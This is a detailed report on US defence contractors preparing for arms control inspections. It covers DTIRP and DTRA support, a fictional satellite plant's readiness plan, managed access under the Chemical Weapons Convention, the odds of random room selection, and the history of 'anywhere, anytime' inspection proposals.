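A more serious conflict can arise between DTRA and the company. If an inspector doubts what a sealed vessel contains, the quickest way to settle the matter might be to show how the process works. That could reveal a company trade secret without harming the Defense Department. The DTRA staff who helped the company prepare may not take its side, because their job is to protect the department's interests and help the country meet its treaty obligations.

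An assistance team may find something wrong, such as a chemical that the company should have declared. The instruction contains no promise to keep a company's disclosures confidential, and a DTRA adviser does not owe the company the loyalty that its own lawyer would. Asking for help is voluntary, and a firm that doubts its records has some reason not to ask, even though it may need the help most. It could reduce the risk by having its own lawyer review the records before inviting the team.

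Instruction 5205.10 assigns DTRA the advisory work but does not mention escorts, and it does not require the agency to use different people for advising and escorting.

### The program in 2026

DTIRP still formally exists. The commercial standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2018), dated August 31, as the active version of the instruction. The revision may have changed little, since the purpose and scope in the catalogue match the 2009 text and still name the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, whose office the department had split in two in February 2018.

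The program is much less visible than it used to be. In February 2013 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's website still linked to a separate DTIRP site, which has since gone offline. The department may have closed the site but kept the service, and there is no public sign that it has formally cancelled or renamed the program. But a security officer looking for DTIRP today will have trouble finding a contact.

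Recent contract notices may be evidence that the work continues. In June 2025, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's (DTRA) *DTRA Arms Control Advisory and Training Support* (2025) invited companies to describe their ability to provide arms control experts at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. In September, DTRA moved the potential purchase into the next fiscal year. On February 11, 2026, a week after New START expired, DTRA's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source Arms Control Subject Matter Expert* (2026) announced that the agency planned to give General Dynamics Information Technology a six-month contract to continue the existing work while DTRA completed the longer-term purchase.

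The award followed on February 27. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Arms Control Subject Matter Expert and Training Support Services* (2026) put its value at $370,007, which would pay for only a few specialists. Federal Compass' *Arms Control Treaty Support Services* (2026), an entry in a commercial contract database, gives a completion date of August 31, 2026. It is unclear what, if anything, has since replaced the contract.

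This contract was probably not meant to help private plants. The notices came from the Strategic Threats Department of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) and do not mention DTIRP. According to a summary of the planned work, DTRA wanted help teaching courses on strategic arms control, certifying the people who carry out treaties, retaining knowledge of how to do so, and improving the skills of allies and partners. The contract is better evidence that DTRA is trying to preserve its knowledge of strategic inspections than that it still sends teams to contractors.

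Some of the services have built their own readiness programs. The Department of the Air Force's March 2026 rules require it to send a base assistance team to the site of a chemical challenge inspection within 12 hours of formal notification. The team includes a DTRA liaison, and its members train together regularly. The Air Force must also hold a training event every three years at a government-owned, contractor-operated plant. The rules' list of acronyms does not include DTIRP, and their references do not include Defense Department Instruction 5205.10.

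This is of limited use to a contractor that owns its plant, because the Air Force's responsibility under the chemical rules is for facilities that it owns and operates. Instruction 5205.10 is still the clearest basis for such a company to request the Defense Department's help. The request should probably go to the office that manages the company's contract, which must consider arms control in its security plans even if DTIRP has no website.

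## Planning at the site before any inspection is announced

A company can do most of its preparation without waiting for a DTIRP team. It records the results in a readiness plan, which describes how the site will receive inspectors. A private company seems free not to write a plan unless its contract requires one. BIS describes the suggestions in its preparation handbook as guidance, but a declared chemical plant must brief the inspectors when they arrive and report its costs afterwards.

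The Defense Department adapted its planning method from operations security, the concealment of everyday clues. The Range Commanders Council's *Operations Security (OPSEC) Guide* (2011), written for military test ranges, reprints a DTIRP brochure that sets out seven steps:

1. List the information that is sensitive.
2. Judge its susceptibility.
3. Study the threat.
4. Look for vulnerabilities.
5. Estimate the risk that a secret will get out.
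6. Weigh the probability.
7. Choose countermeasures and put them in place.

DTIRP added susceptibility and probability for arms control, but its brochure does not define either term. Susceptibility can reasonably be read as whether inspectors could come across the information during a lawful visit, and probability as how likely such a visit is. The U.S. Army's *Operations Security (OPSEC)* (2005) also covers inspections under the INF Treaty, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

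The seven steps are mostly about protection. Site staff also need to know which treaties could bring inspectors there, what evidence they can offer in place of anything they cover up, and who will do what during an inspection. A fictional plant helps show how these preparations work together.

### The Tarn Valley plant

Tarn Valley builds satellites for commercial customers and the Defense Department. The company owns the land and all six buildings, which stand inside one fence with a single gate on the south side. A road runs north from the gate.

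Building 1, the offices, is just inside the gate. Building 2 is the solvent store, Building 3 is a materials laboratory, and Building 4 is a cell for testing the small thrusters that steer satellites. These three are on the west side of the road and share one drain, which runs to a treatment tank by the west fence.

Building 5, the satellite hall, and Building 6, the warehouse, are on the east side. The hall houses a special access program and has no windows. Its loading door faces the warehouse across a yard that is not visible from the road. Its drain exits through the north wall, where staff can reach it from outside.

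### List the treaties that could reach the site

New START has expired. Tarn Valley makes and uses no chemicals in amounts it would have to declare, so it receives no routine chemical inspections. But another member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could still request a challenge inspection of the site, so the convention goes on the list.

An IAEA visit is harder to rule out. The agency's inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places "at or near" a location that the United States has declared, and the nuclear agreements do not define the phrase. For its own planning, the Department of the Air Force counts a program as "near" if it is within ten miles of the declared location or has a business relationship with it at any distance. If Tarn Valley buys parts from a firm 200 miles away that has declared some nuclear-related work, it is near that firm by the Air Force's definition and should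 plan for a visit. Notice for these visits is usually two to 24 hours but can be shorter in exceptional circumstances.

### List what the site must protect, and who owns it

The company next lists its secrets and the owner of each. Each entry needs the name and telephone number of someone who can decide, at any hour, what inspectors may see. The facility security officer can compile the list but probably cannot write it alone. The Range Commanders Council recommends a working group of the people who manage and develop the item in question, because they know best which details matter.

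The list should include unclassified clues, which security staff call indicators. The Council's examples include work schedules, shipping requests, job advertisements, purchase requests and safety reports. A job advertisement for an infrared optics engineer reveals little by itself, but it might suggest what a satellite does and when it will fly when combined with a crate addressed to a launch site and a cleaning schedule for March.

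Many of these items are sensitive only for a time. A launch date, for example, stops being secret after the launch. A site that never removes old entries will end up covering things that no longer matter.

### Work out what an inspector could learn

Someone then walks the likely inspection route and notes what a knowledgeable stranger could learn at each stop. Inspectors can see labels, whiteboards and the number of workstations as well as the hardware. A photograph lets a specialist who never visited the plant study a part for hours, and a chemical analyzer can identify the ingredients of a coating as easily as a banned substance. Samples can reveal the same kind of information, and they may leave the site. Records can reveal customers, dates and quantities. In interviews, the main danger is that a helpful engineer will volunteer more than the inspector asked for.

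Inspectors can also combine what they learn. Suppose the technicians in Building 5 use 40 liters of a cleaning solvent on each satellite. If the solvent ledger shows that the building used 480 liters last year, an inspector who knows the usual amount per satellite can work out that the company built about 12 satellites, without seeing a classified document. The company can avoid this by giving only the solvent total for the whole site, which still answers a question about what chemicals the site holds.

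The Range Commanders Council says a vulnerability exists when an adversary can collect an indicator, analyze it and act on it in time to benefit. Planners then judge how likely that is and how much harm it would do, though the Council admits that both judgments are subjective. The Air Force uses a similar security vulnerability assessment for IAEA visits, in which the unit responsible for a program identifies what inspectors could compromise and rates the threat to each item. The unit's own leaders may do this with help from security staff.

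### Choose the cheapest adequate protection

DTIRP's brochure sets three tests for a countermeasure:

- It should cost less than the information is worth.
- It should be unobtrusive, so that it does not attract the inspectors' attention.
- It should protect the secret while still letting inspectors confirm that the protected item does not violate the treaty.

The first test justifies too much spending if planners ignore the odds of an inspection. Suppose a trade secret is worth $10 million, the chance of an inspection over the next ten years is 1 in 500, and an inspection of the unprepared site would have an even chance of revealing the secret. The expected loss is $10 million × 1/500 × 1/2, or $10,000. A $3,000 cover is therefore worth buying, but a $250,000 wall is not, even though it costs far less than the secret is worth. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses. The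 calculation also works better for the company's own secrets than for the government's, which have no market price and which the company has no right to leave exposed.

The cheapest measures are often good enough. BIS and the Air Force suggest removing sensitive papers, logging off computers and shrouding equipment, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists much the same measures as permitted. BIS also suggests planning a route that avoids the sensitive area, limiting how many inspectors enter it, and blacking out unrelated parts of records. The Air Force also suggests sending non-essential staff away during the visit.

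Whether a measure is adequate depends on exactly what is secret. A fitted sheet hides the surface of a satellite but shows its size and outline. If the outline is secret, staff need to disguise it with a rigid frame under the sheet or move the satellite to another room. Covering an object can also reveal that it is sensitive. If Tarn Valley shrouds one object in an otherwise open building, every inspector will know where the secret is. BIS suggests that a site may do better to "hide in place", leaving an object where it is and arranging the route and presentation so that nobody has a reason to notice it.

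### Prepare evidence for each protected place

Wherever the plan limits access, the company needs another way to answer the inspectors' question, so it is best to begin by identifying that question. A chemical inspector at Tarn Valley wants to know whether anyone is making or storing chemical weapons, and does not need to know what the satellite takes pictures of.

| Building | Secret and owner | Likely question | Protection | Substitute evidence |
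|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offices | Customer names and delivery dates; the company and its customers | What chemicals does the site buy, and for what? | Clear desks and whiteboards; log off computers; use a bare meeting room | Site diagram; purchase records with customers and prices blacked out |
| 2. Solvent store | Program codes on drums and the amounts each building draws; the Defense Department | Do any drums hold ingredients for chemical weapons? | Cover the codes; give totals for the whole site | Access to every drum; stock list; supplier safety sheets; a sample from any drum the inspectors choose |
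| 3. Materials laboratory | Recipe for a heat-resistant coating; the company | Could staff make a toxic agent in the fume hoods? | Lock away notebooks; turn off instrument screens | Access to every hood and cupboard; chemical inventory; a test that reports only whether listed chemicals are present |
| 4. Thruster test cell | Export-controlled performance data; the company, with release subject to government approval | Why do staff wear protective suits, and what does the exhaust scrubber remove? | Stop tests; cover gauges; clear data screens | Monthly fuel totals; a sample of scrubber liquid; an interview with the safety engineer |
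| 5. Satellite hall | The satellite's shape, purpose and customer; the Defense Department, under a special access program | Why does a guarded, windowless building need so much ventilation? | Move the satellite to a closed inner bay; admit two inspectors on a fixed route | A view of the outer bay; an airflow test at the door; drain and exhaust samples taken outside |
| 6. Warehouse | Contents and destinations of crates; the Defense Department and commercial customers | Could the crates hold chemical munitions? | Cover addresses; keep classified crates together | Inspectors choose crates at random, and staff open those with no secret contents; weights and outside swabs for the rest |

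Building 2 is the easiest building to open because it contains almost nothing secret, even though it looks like the most worrying place for a chemical inspection. Generous access there gives the inspectors less reason to press for access to Building 5.

Building 4 is likely to raise more suspicion, because an inspector would also expect to find toxic liquid, protective suits and an exhaust scrubber at a secret weapons laboratory. The liquid is hydrazine, a rocket fuel that is not on the convention's schedules. The company can show that its fuel deliveries roughly match the fuel it burned. It should use monthly totals, because the amount burned in a single test could reveal the thruster's efficiency.

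The airflow test in Building 5 checks whether air flows into or out of the room. A satellite cleanroom normally keeps its air pressure slightly higher than the pressure outside to keep dust out, while a laboratory that handles toxic agents normally keeps its pressure lower to hold any vapor in. An inspector can check the direction by holding a strip of tissue at a partly open door. The result is fairly weak evidence by itself, since staff could reverse the fans before the visit, but it is more persuasive alongside clean samples from the drain and exhaust. Even then, the closed inner bay remains a gap in the evidence, and the planners should expect the inspectors to ask about it.

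### Get approval early for a special access program

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) applies to contractors whose contracts require access to such programs. Paragraph 3.8 requires protection against unauthorized or accidental disclosure during arms control verification, including overflights. It commits the department to obeying applicable international law, but adds that the need to comply with an international organization "does not, by itself, authorize" revealing program information. Someone with the proper authority must approve the disclosure.

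Without a written readiness plan, which the paragraph does not expressly require, Tarn Valley would struggle to protect Building 5 at a few hours' notice, because the company cannot decide alone what inspectors may see there. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve disclosures to foreign governments unless they have delegated the decision, and a contractor is unlikely to get that approval while inspectors are waiting to enter.

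Ideally, the company designs a visit that reveals no program information, and the government's program security officer agrees to it in advance. The agreement should cover where the satellite will go, how close an inspector may come to the inner bay, and what an escort may say about the building. The company can also request counterintelligence help, but the program security officer or the program's security manager must approve the request first.

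A complete readiness plan is also a security risk because it identifies everything secret on the site. The company can put the details for Building 5 in a separate annex stored in the program's approved space. The main plan then needs only a telephone number for that building and an instruction to keep everyone out until the program's staff arrive. Even these entries might reveal too much if the program's presence at the plant is secret, so the program security officer should check the wording.

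The Air Force's arms control instruction applies to contractors that have agreed by contract to follow Air Force rules and to contractors at the service's own research laboratories. These contractors must refer any arms control question about a special access program to the service's security or special investigations offices. Air Force commands must make sure that each base either has a general support plan adequate for a challenge inspection or writes a dedicated one. This duty would not normally apply to Tarn Valley, which is not a base. But if the program in Building 5 belongs to the Air Force, the service may have to assess how exposed the program is to an IAEA visit, and would need the company's help.

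### Assign roles and rehearse them

In an older edition of its handbook, BIS suggests that the site name a person to decide on confidential information and access, a technical contact, a records expert and escorts, with legal and press staff available if needed. It expects the inspectors to split into two groups, one to tour the plant and one to check documents. The site therefore needs enough escorts for both groups, and its decision-maker needs a deputy. BIS also advises against giving the inspectors staff telephone numbers.

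The On-Site Inspection Agency's *BISON Guide for Initial and Systematic Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), prepared by the contractor DynMeridian, is a short checklist from the DTIRP outreach series. It covers an inspection from first notice to cleanup. It is meant for declared sites, which already have a declaration and perhaps a draft facility agreement, but most of its questions are also useful to an undeclared site such as Tarn Valley. The table below combines these questions with advice from BIS and steps the plant could take in advance.

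| Subject | Questions for the site | What Tarn Valley can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts | Do they need more training? How will they coordinate with government escorts? | Name an escort and a deputy for each building |
| Briefing | Does it include everything the rules require? Is the site diagram clear? Have staff rehearsed it? | Prepare a safety talk, a map and a simple process diagram without flow rates or yields |
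| Access | Where must the site limit access? How else can it resolve a question? | Agree on the measures in the six-building table with the owner of each secret |
| Photographs | Which views are sensitive? Can the site allow pictures of things that look ambiguous? | Choose camera positions, such as one that shows the scrubber but not the gauges |
| Records | Which ones support the site's account? Which must not leave? Is there secure storage? | Make blacked-out copies and set aside a lockable cabinet |
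| Interviews | Who is available, and who has had a briefing? What if inspectors ask for someone else? | Brief two people for each subject, including one from the night shift |
| Sampling | Would the contents or location of a sample cause trouble? Is there an alternative? | Mark sampling points on the drain and test what a sample would reveal |
| Preliminary findings | Is the inspectors' draft accurate? Does the site have copies of every attachment? | Choose two people who can check it quickly |
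| Recovery | Did the protections work? Did inspectors learn anything they should not have? What did the visit cost? | Prepare forms for daily notes and staff hours |

At declared plants, the briefing can last up to three hours and does not count toward the inspection's time limit. The company can use the briefing to propose an inspection plan, which the inspectors may adopt or change. At Tarn Valley, a sensible plan would start with Buildings 2, 3 and 4, giving the program's staff more time to prepare the satellite hall.

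Staff will use the daily notes after the inspectors leave. If they later realize that a label in the warehouse was uncovered, they will need to know who walked past it and whether anyone took a photograph. For declared plants, BIS requires a report of the total cost within 90 days, including staff time, legal fees and lost production. The report will be much easier to prepare if staff record their hours as they go.

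In its questions about interviews, the On-Site Inspection Agency asks who should not speak to the inspectors, and suggests a "disgruntled employee". Companies should treat that suggestion with some caution. A company has good reason to keep someone from discussing classified work, but a resentful employee might also be the person who knows about a violation. Inspectors would reasonably become suspicious if they discovered that the company had kept that person away. The plan should give a security reason for each person it excludes.

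DTIRP recommends classroom briefings, exercises and mock inspections. For a mock inspection at Tarn Valley, the company could ask two engineers from another of its sites to play the inspectors and find out as much as they can. Only people with access to the program could rehearse inside Building 5. The On-Site Inspection Agency's 32-minute training film for facility managers, *Managed Access Under the CWC* (1998), has been online since 2023.

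### Is the plan worth its cost?

A manager at Tarn Valley could reasonably object to this planning. The plant has nothing to declare, so inspectors might never come. Planning would take engineers and security staff weeks, and the customer might not pay for it. Plans also go out of date. After three years, some of the people on the telephone list will have left, and there may be a different satellite in the hall.

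The usual reason for planning early is that short notice leaves no time to make a plan later. A company has four hours to answer BIS's request for consent. A Schedule 2 plant may have only 48 hours before inspectors arrive, and the IAEA can give two hours' notice. Government advisers can help once notice arrives, but they cannot tell by looking at a crate which customer owns the secret inside. BIS used to offer declared plants a free assistance visit before any notice, but the current edition of its handbook describes only help after notice.

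This reply is persuasive for tasks that take longer than the notice period. Tarn Valley could not design a frame for the satellite, get three customers to agree on a route and obtain the program security officer's approval in an afternoon. But its staff could clear desks, log off computers and cover crate labels in a few hours, and a one-page checklist is enough for these tasks. The company can therefore spend most of its planning time on approvals, routes and the evidence for Buildings 4 and 5, and leave the rest until an inspection is announced.

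Some of the work is useful even if no inspector comes. Accurate chemical inventories help with fire safety and environmental rules, and a route that hides the satellite hall from inspectors will also hide it from commercial customers. To keep its plan current, Tarn Valley could adopt the Air Force's rule that treaty compliance officers review their base's plans when they take the job and every year after that. It should also review the plan whenever it wins a classified contract or moves secret work to another building.

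## Managed access: what inspectors may be denied and what they are owed in return

The staff at the fictional Tarn Valley plant planned to cover crate labels and move a satellite behind a partition. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, would allow both measures in a real challenge inspection. The Inspected State Party, the country whose site is under inspection, must let the inspection team inside the site's boundary. The two sides then negotiate how much the team may see at each place within it. The treaty calls this managed access. For example, the whole team might walk through one building, send a single inspector into the next, and view a third only from its doorway.

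The two sides also negotiate what the inspectors may do in each place, what information the host team will supply, and which tasks the host's staff will perform. Using the host's staff is helpful at a cleared facility because a technician with the right clearance can wipe a machine for chemical traces while an inspector who may not go near it watches the technician's hands.

### Unimpeded access, agreed access and refusal

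Tarn Valley has declared nothing, so managed access would apply to the whole site. At a declared chemical site, the inspectors' rights depend on what the company makes and where on the site they want to go. BIS gives the general rules for sites that have no facility agreement:

| Declared activity | Access to the declared plant | Access to the rest of the plant site |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Unimpeded | Not applicable |
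| Schedule 2 chemicals | Unimpeded | Managed |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Unimpeded | Agreed |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Managed | Agreed |

Under unimpeded access, inspectors may go wherever in the plant their task requires, without negotiating over each room. Under agreed access, they may enter only if the host team consents. Under managed access, which falls between the two, the host must provide some access but can negotiate how much. In a challenge inspection, inspectors get managed access to areas that routine inspections do not cover.

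The Convention gives a challenged country no right to refuse an inspection by keeping inspectors out of the site altogether, as Masahiko Asada notes in a chapter of the same review of the treaty's early years that includes Mathews's chapter. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe was more lenient. It let a country refuse a challenge inspection as long as it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons covered by the treaty, according to Greco (1991), *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*.

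### What each side owes the other

The Inspected State Party must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking account of its constitutional limits on searches and its duties toward private property. It may take the measures necessary to protect national security. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means. It may not use these protections to hide a violation.

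For their part, inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they think will work, and may not look for or record information clearly unrelated to the accusation. If they collect something that later proves irrelevant, they may not keep it. They must also consider any changes to their plan that the host suggests to protect sensitive items, even late in the inspection.

The ban on hiding a violation is hard to enforce by itself, because an inspector cannot tell whether a sheet hides a violation without looking under it. In practice, the duty to offer other evidence matters more, and it applies separately to every object, room, container and vehicle that the host protects. If the host team covers twelve machines and closes three rooms, it must offer evidence for each of the fifteen. It can lift part of a cover, let inspectors look into a room from the entrance, or use another method.

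"Every reasonable effort" is a duty to try, so a host that tries hard and fails to convince the inspectors has not necessarily broken the treaty. The text does not define what is reasonable, and nobody at the site can rule on it. It is also unclear who makes the final decision on a protective measure. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host a right to protect sensitive things, but *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, says the host can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree to it.

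The difference may matter little when inspectors ask to enter a classified room. Both sides have a reason to reach an agreement, because the inspectors cannot force their way in, but their final report must assess how much access the host gave, and the OPCW's Executive Council will read it.

Cooper, who advised the British delegation at the treaty talks, recommends in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that the host prepare for this negotiation by setting a "bottom line" for each sensitive place. This is the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that the host must hide for genuine security reasons. The host can open with a more restrictive offer, which may satisfy the inspectors, and give ground until it reaches that line. But Cooper also reports that British inspectors became more suspicious when they had to fight for every concession. A host that opens with an offer far more restrictive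 than its bottom line may therefore lose the inspectors' trust, even if it protects a few secrets.

Tucker's workshop was less enthusiastic about managed access, noting that only the host asks for it and that it offers inspectors few if any benefits. That is true for a single locked room, but inspectors benefit because managed access gets them into sites that governments would otherwise have kept out of the treaty.

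### What each protective measure hides and shows

The Convention lists several protective measures as examples, so the two sides can also invent their own.

Removing sensitive papers from an office hides customers, dates and designs while leaving the benches, sinks and cupboards in view. But it also looks much like removing evidence. Inspectors use purchase orders, log books and overtime sheets to check what they are told about a site, and a violator would remove an invoice for a nerve-agent ingredient before anything else. Tucker points out that staff could carry documents out in their own cars, which inspectors have no right to search. Offering blacked-out copies, as Tarn Valley planned to do, would reduce the suspicion.

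Shrouding hides an object's details but not its rough size. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, escorts could keep inspectors out of any container with a dimension of less than two meters, because the treaty limited large items such as tanks. No similar size threshold works for chemical weapons, because an artillery shell can be less than a meter long and a flask of nerve agent fits in a coat pocket. A small shroud can therefore conceal a few weapons, though not a production line.

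Inspectors can sometimes use instruments to check a covered item without removing the cover. Cooper suggests X-rays, ultrasound and neutron activation analysis for checking what a munition contains. Ultrasound can help distinguish a liquid filling from a solid one, and neutrons make some chemical elements give off recognizable radiation. The host risks revealing too much, because an X-ray might rule out nerve agent but also show inspectors the design that the cover was meant to protect.

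Logging off computers and turning off gauges hides data while leaving the equipment visible. This protects readings that would reveal a company's recipe, but those readings may also be the best evidence of what its reactor has been making. The host could offer monthly totals or a few selected readings instead. In 2002, inspectors could do little to check such figures against the computer files because the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing. They could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed.

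To protect a secret coating or fuel, the host may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's schedules or the substances they break down into. The inspectors' main instrument separates the chemicals in a sample, breaks each one into fragments and records the fragments' masses. A computer then compares the resulting pattern with a library of known chemicals.

The OPCW limits what inspectors can see during chemical analysis with "blinding" software, which has five levels. At the highest, the screen shows only whether a Schedule 1 chemical was found, not which one. The analyst cannot see whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. Switching to a less restrictive level partway through is difficult and would probably require a second machine. The team has little room for mistakes because, by the OPCW's estimate, it could analyze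 only five to seven samples at the site.

A blinded analysis can also miss a real weapon. Mathews explains that the software uses a restricted database, so a toxic chemical outside it produces no alarm. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended adding some unlisted chemicals that a country could use in weapons. Tucker's workshop preferred to run the full analysis with the host's representatives present. That would give the inspectors a more reliable answer but protect less information, because they would also see the full result.

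In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. At a pilot plant, for example, one inspector could walk through while the rest of the team waited at the door. This limits how many people see the plant's layout and still gives the team an eyewitness. But that inspector has no colleague to confirm an impression or notice what they missed, and an expert in auditing records may not recognize a suspicious pipe. For the host, one well-chosen specialist can be a bigger security risk than four generalists, so the two sides may disagree about whom to send.

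### The mathematics of choosing rooms at random

Random selective access lets the host limit how much the inspectors see while the inspectors choose the places. The British government devised it during practice inspections, after inspectors had fought for access to buildings that turned out to be empty. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the team choose 20 percent of the visible bunkers. At a site that developed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided a very sensitive building into about forty zones and let the team choose up to 20 percent of them.

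The method's strength depends on how many rooms a violation would occupy. Suppose a building has N rooms, k of them contain something illicit, and the inspectors choose m rooms at random. C(N, m) stands for the number of different ways to choose m rooms from N. The inspectors miss everything if all their choices fall among the N − k innocent rooms, which can happen in C(N − k, m) ways. The chance of finding at least one illicit room is therefore:

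P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

If inspectors choose 10 of 40 rooms and one room is illicit, they have a 10 in 40, or 25 percent, chance of finding it. With two illicit rooms, they miss the first with probability 30/40. If they miss it, 29 of the other 39 rooms are also unchosen, so they miss both with probability 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56 percent. That leaves a 44 percent chance of finding at least one. With four illicit rooms, that chance rises to 70 percent.

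| Illicit rooms out of 40 | Inspectors choose 8 | Inspectors choose 10 | Inspectors choose 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 61% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A team that chose eight of forty zones would miss a single illicit zone four times out of five, but would miss a production line spread across ten zones only about 8 percent of the time. Cooper wrote that the inspectors' free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes" ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the British building, but these odds don't support that claim for a small cache.

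A clean result should also reduce an inspector's suspicion less than one might expect. Suppose an inspector thinks a building is equally likely to have no illicit rooms or exactly one. After finding nothing in 10 of the 40 rooms, the inspector should put the chance of a violation at (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or about 43 percent. If the suspected violation would need four rooms, the chance falls from 50 to about 23 percent.

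A government deciding whether to cheat may still find a 20 percent chance of exposure too high. This deterrent is weaker once the inspectors have arrived, because a guilty host would much rather risk opening eight zones than open all forty.

The formula assumes that nobody can move illicit material after the inspectors choose where to look. At the air force station, the inspectors waited while staff masked the weapons in the chosen bunkers. This might have given a dishonest host time to remove something, so the exercise included checks on the host's representatives as they went in and out. In an ordinary building, the inspectors would also have to watch connecting doors, lifts and service tunnels.

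The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize illicit material when they see it. If they recognize it only 60 percent of the time, the chance of finding a single illicit room by choosing 10 of 40 falls from 25 to 15 percent. For four illicit rooms, it falls from 70 to about 49 percent. Shrouding inside the chosen rooms makes recognition harder, so combining shrouding with a limit on the number of rooms weakens both measures.

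Subdividing the chosen zones further reduces the inspectors' chance of finding a hidden object. The British hosts split some very sensitive zones into smaller ones and offered the inspectors access to a percentage of those. If the inspectors see 20 percent of the zones and then 20 percent of each chosen zone, their chance of finding a single hidden object is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

Random choice also keeps inspectors from using what they already know. In the fictional scenario at Tucker's workshop, inspectors chose 5 of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, and some participants thought this was a misuse of the method. The method works best where the spaces look alike from outside and have the same purpose, as storage bunkers do. Laboratory rooms differ, and several participants wanted the inspectors to walk through the building with the doors open before choosing.

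That first walk could help the inspectors a great deal. Suppose only 12 of a building's 40 rooms have the ventilation needed to make a toxic agent. If the inspectors choose 10 of those 12, their chance of finding a single illicit production room is 83 percent, compared with 25 percent if they choose 10 of the 40 at random. But the walk also shows them the whole building. The British hosts had used random selection partly to stop the inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, from working out the building's purpose.

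### Places that covering cannot protect

The U.S. Navy bars international inspectors from nuclear propulsion spaces, the compartments that contain a ship's reactor and machinery. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAV Instruction 5710.28* (2010), written for IAEA inspections, explains that because of the plant's "unique design and configuration," entering these spaces is equivalent to accessing classified information. It also states that shrouding would be inadequate and would probably prevent essential monitoring of the plant.

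The United States can invoke its national security exclusion when it refuses IAEA inspectors access to propulsion spaces, but not when it refuses OPCW inspectors. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAV Instruction 5710.27A* (2018) accepts that a challenge inspection can include a submarine but bars OPCW inspectors from propulsion spaces. These positions are compatible if inspectors can board the submarine but must stop at the compartment's hatch. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires access to the site but sets no minimum for each room, so the negotiated access to one compartment could presumably be zero.

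The United States would then owe the inspectors some other evidence about the compartment. It could offer wipes from the hatch, an air sample tested only for listed chemicals, and records of what the crew brought aboard. It could also argue that a cramped machinery space is poorly suited to making nerve agent. None of this would rule out a few sealed flasks in the compartment. Letting inspectors choose rooms at random elsewhere on the submarine would not help either, because they could never choose the closed compartment.

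Private shipyards build the Navy's nuclear submarines, so a contractor could face the same problem with an unfinished submarine. The Navy's instructions bind its own organizations, but the shipyard's duty to protect the design would come from its contracts and the law on nuclear secrets.

John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, told Tucker's workshop that no building is so sensitive that a host cannot provide some form of access. The Navy makes a good case that covering the machinery would fail, but other methods might work. For instance, inspectors can get information from an air sample taken from the compartment without looking inside.

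A secret shape causes a similar problem on land. A contractor might test radar antennas in a hall whose dimensions and curved inner walls would reveal which wavelengths the antennas use. Removing papers and covering the antennas would not hide the walls, and the secret would still be revealed if inspectors only looked in from the entrance or if only one of them went inside. If satellite photographs already show the same shape from outside, the company should first ask whether the shape is still secret.

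If the hall's shape is sensitive, the staff could build a covered walkway of opaque curtains and divide the floor into curtained cells. The inspectors would choose some of the cells to enter and see nothing beyond each one. But they can still estimate the hall's size if they know what share of the cells they entered. If they enter 10 cells and know that these are 25 percent of the total, they can work out that there are 40. If every cell measures three meters by three, the floor area is about 360 square meters.

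The staff could vary the size of the cells to hide the area without changing the chance of choosing a particular cell. The inspectors would still have to trust that the 40 cells cover the whole floor, because checking would mean seeing the hall. The company could support its account with samples from the drains and exhaust ducts. Asada quotes an arms control expert as saying that modern equipment can find traces of chemical agents in the vessels that produced them, even after extensive cleaning. However, getting a sample from the right place is difficult.

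### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

The United States first proposed a much simpler inspection regime. In a 1984 directive held by the Reagan Library, President Reagan decided to offer "anywhere-anytime" challenge inspections of military sites and others that a government owned or controlled. Vice President George Bush presented the American draft treaty that April to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Bush argued that chemical weapons and the plants that make them look so much like ordinary weapons and plants that only close inspection can distinguish them, so the draft offered inspectors an "open invitation."

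A 1984 Soviet publication, available from the Marxists Internet Archive, objected to the plan's limit to government property, arguing that it would open the Soviet Union's state-owned factories while leaving out private American chemical companies. It added that Western and non-aligned countries with nationalized industries would have the same problem. The final Convention dropped the limit.

Britain did much to turn challenge inspection into a procedure. In Hansard's *Disarmament Policy*, from January 1989, a minister credited a 1986 British proposal as the main source of the challenge inspection idea then under discussion. The British government also ran practice inspections at its own sites. According to Hansard (1990), it wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, and it gave the results to the Geneva conference in July 1990.

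By then the tone of the talks had softened, and in August the negotiators agreed to replace the term "challenge inspection" with "inspection on request". The scope had not changed. In December, Cooper wrote that a country could still ask for an inspection "anytime, anywhere" and that the other side could not refuse. The final treaty went back to "challenge inspection".

Several parties wanted limits on inspectors' access, including the United States, which had first proposed unlimited access. In November 1991, Greco reported that some developing countries were citing national security to resist intrusive inspections, and that support was growing within the American administration for a limited right of refusal. The chemical industry supported the treaty but wanted protection for its trade secrets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a critical assessment, reported that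 the Bush administration had admitted its earlier "anywhere, at any time" proposal was unrealistic.

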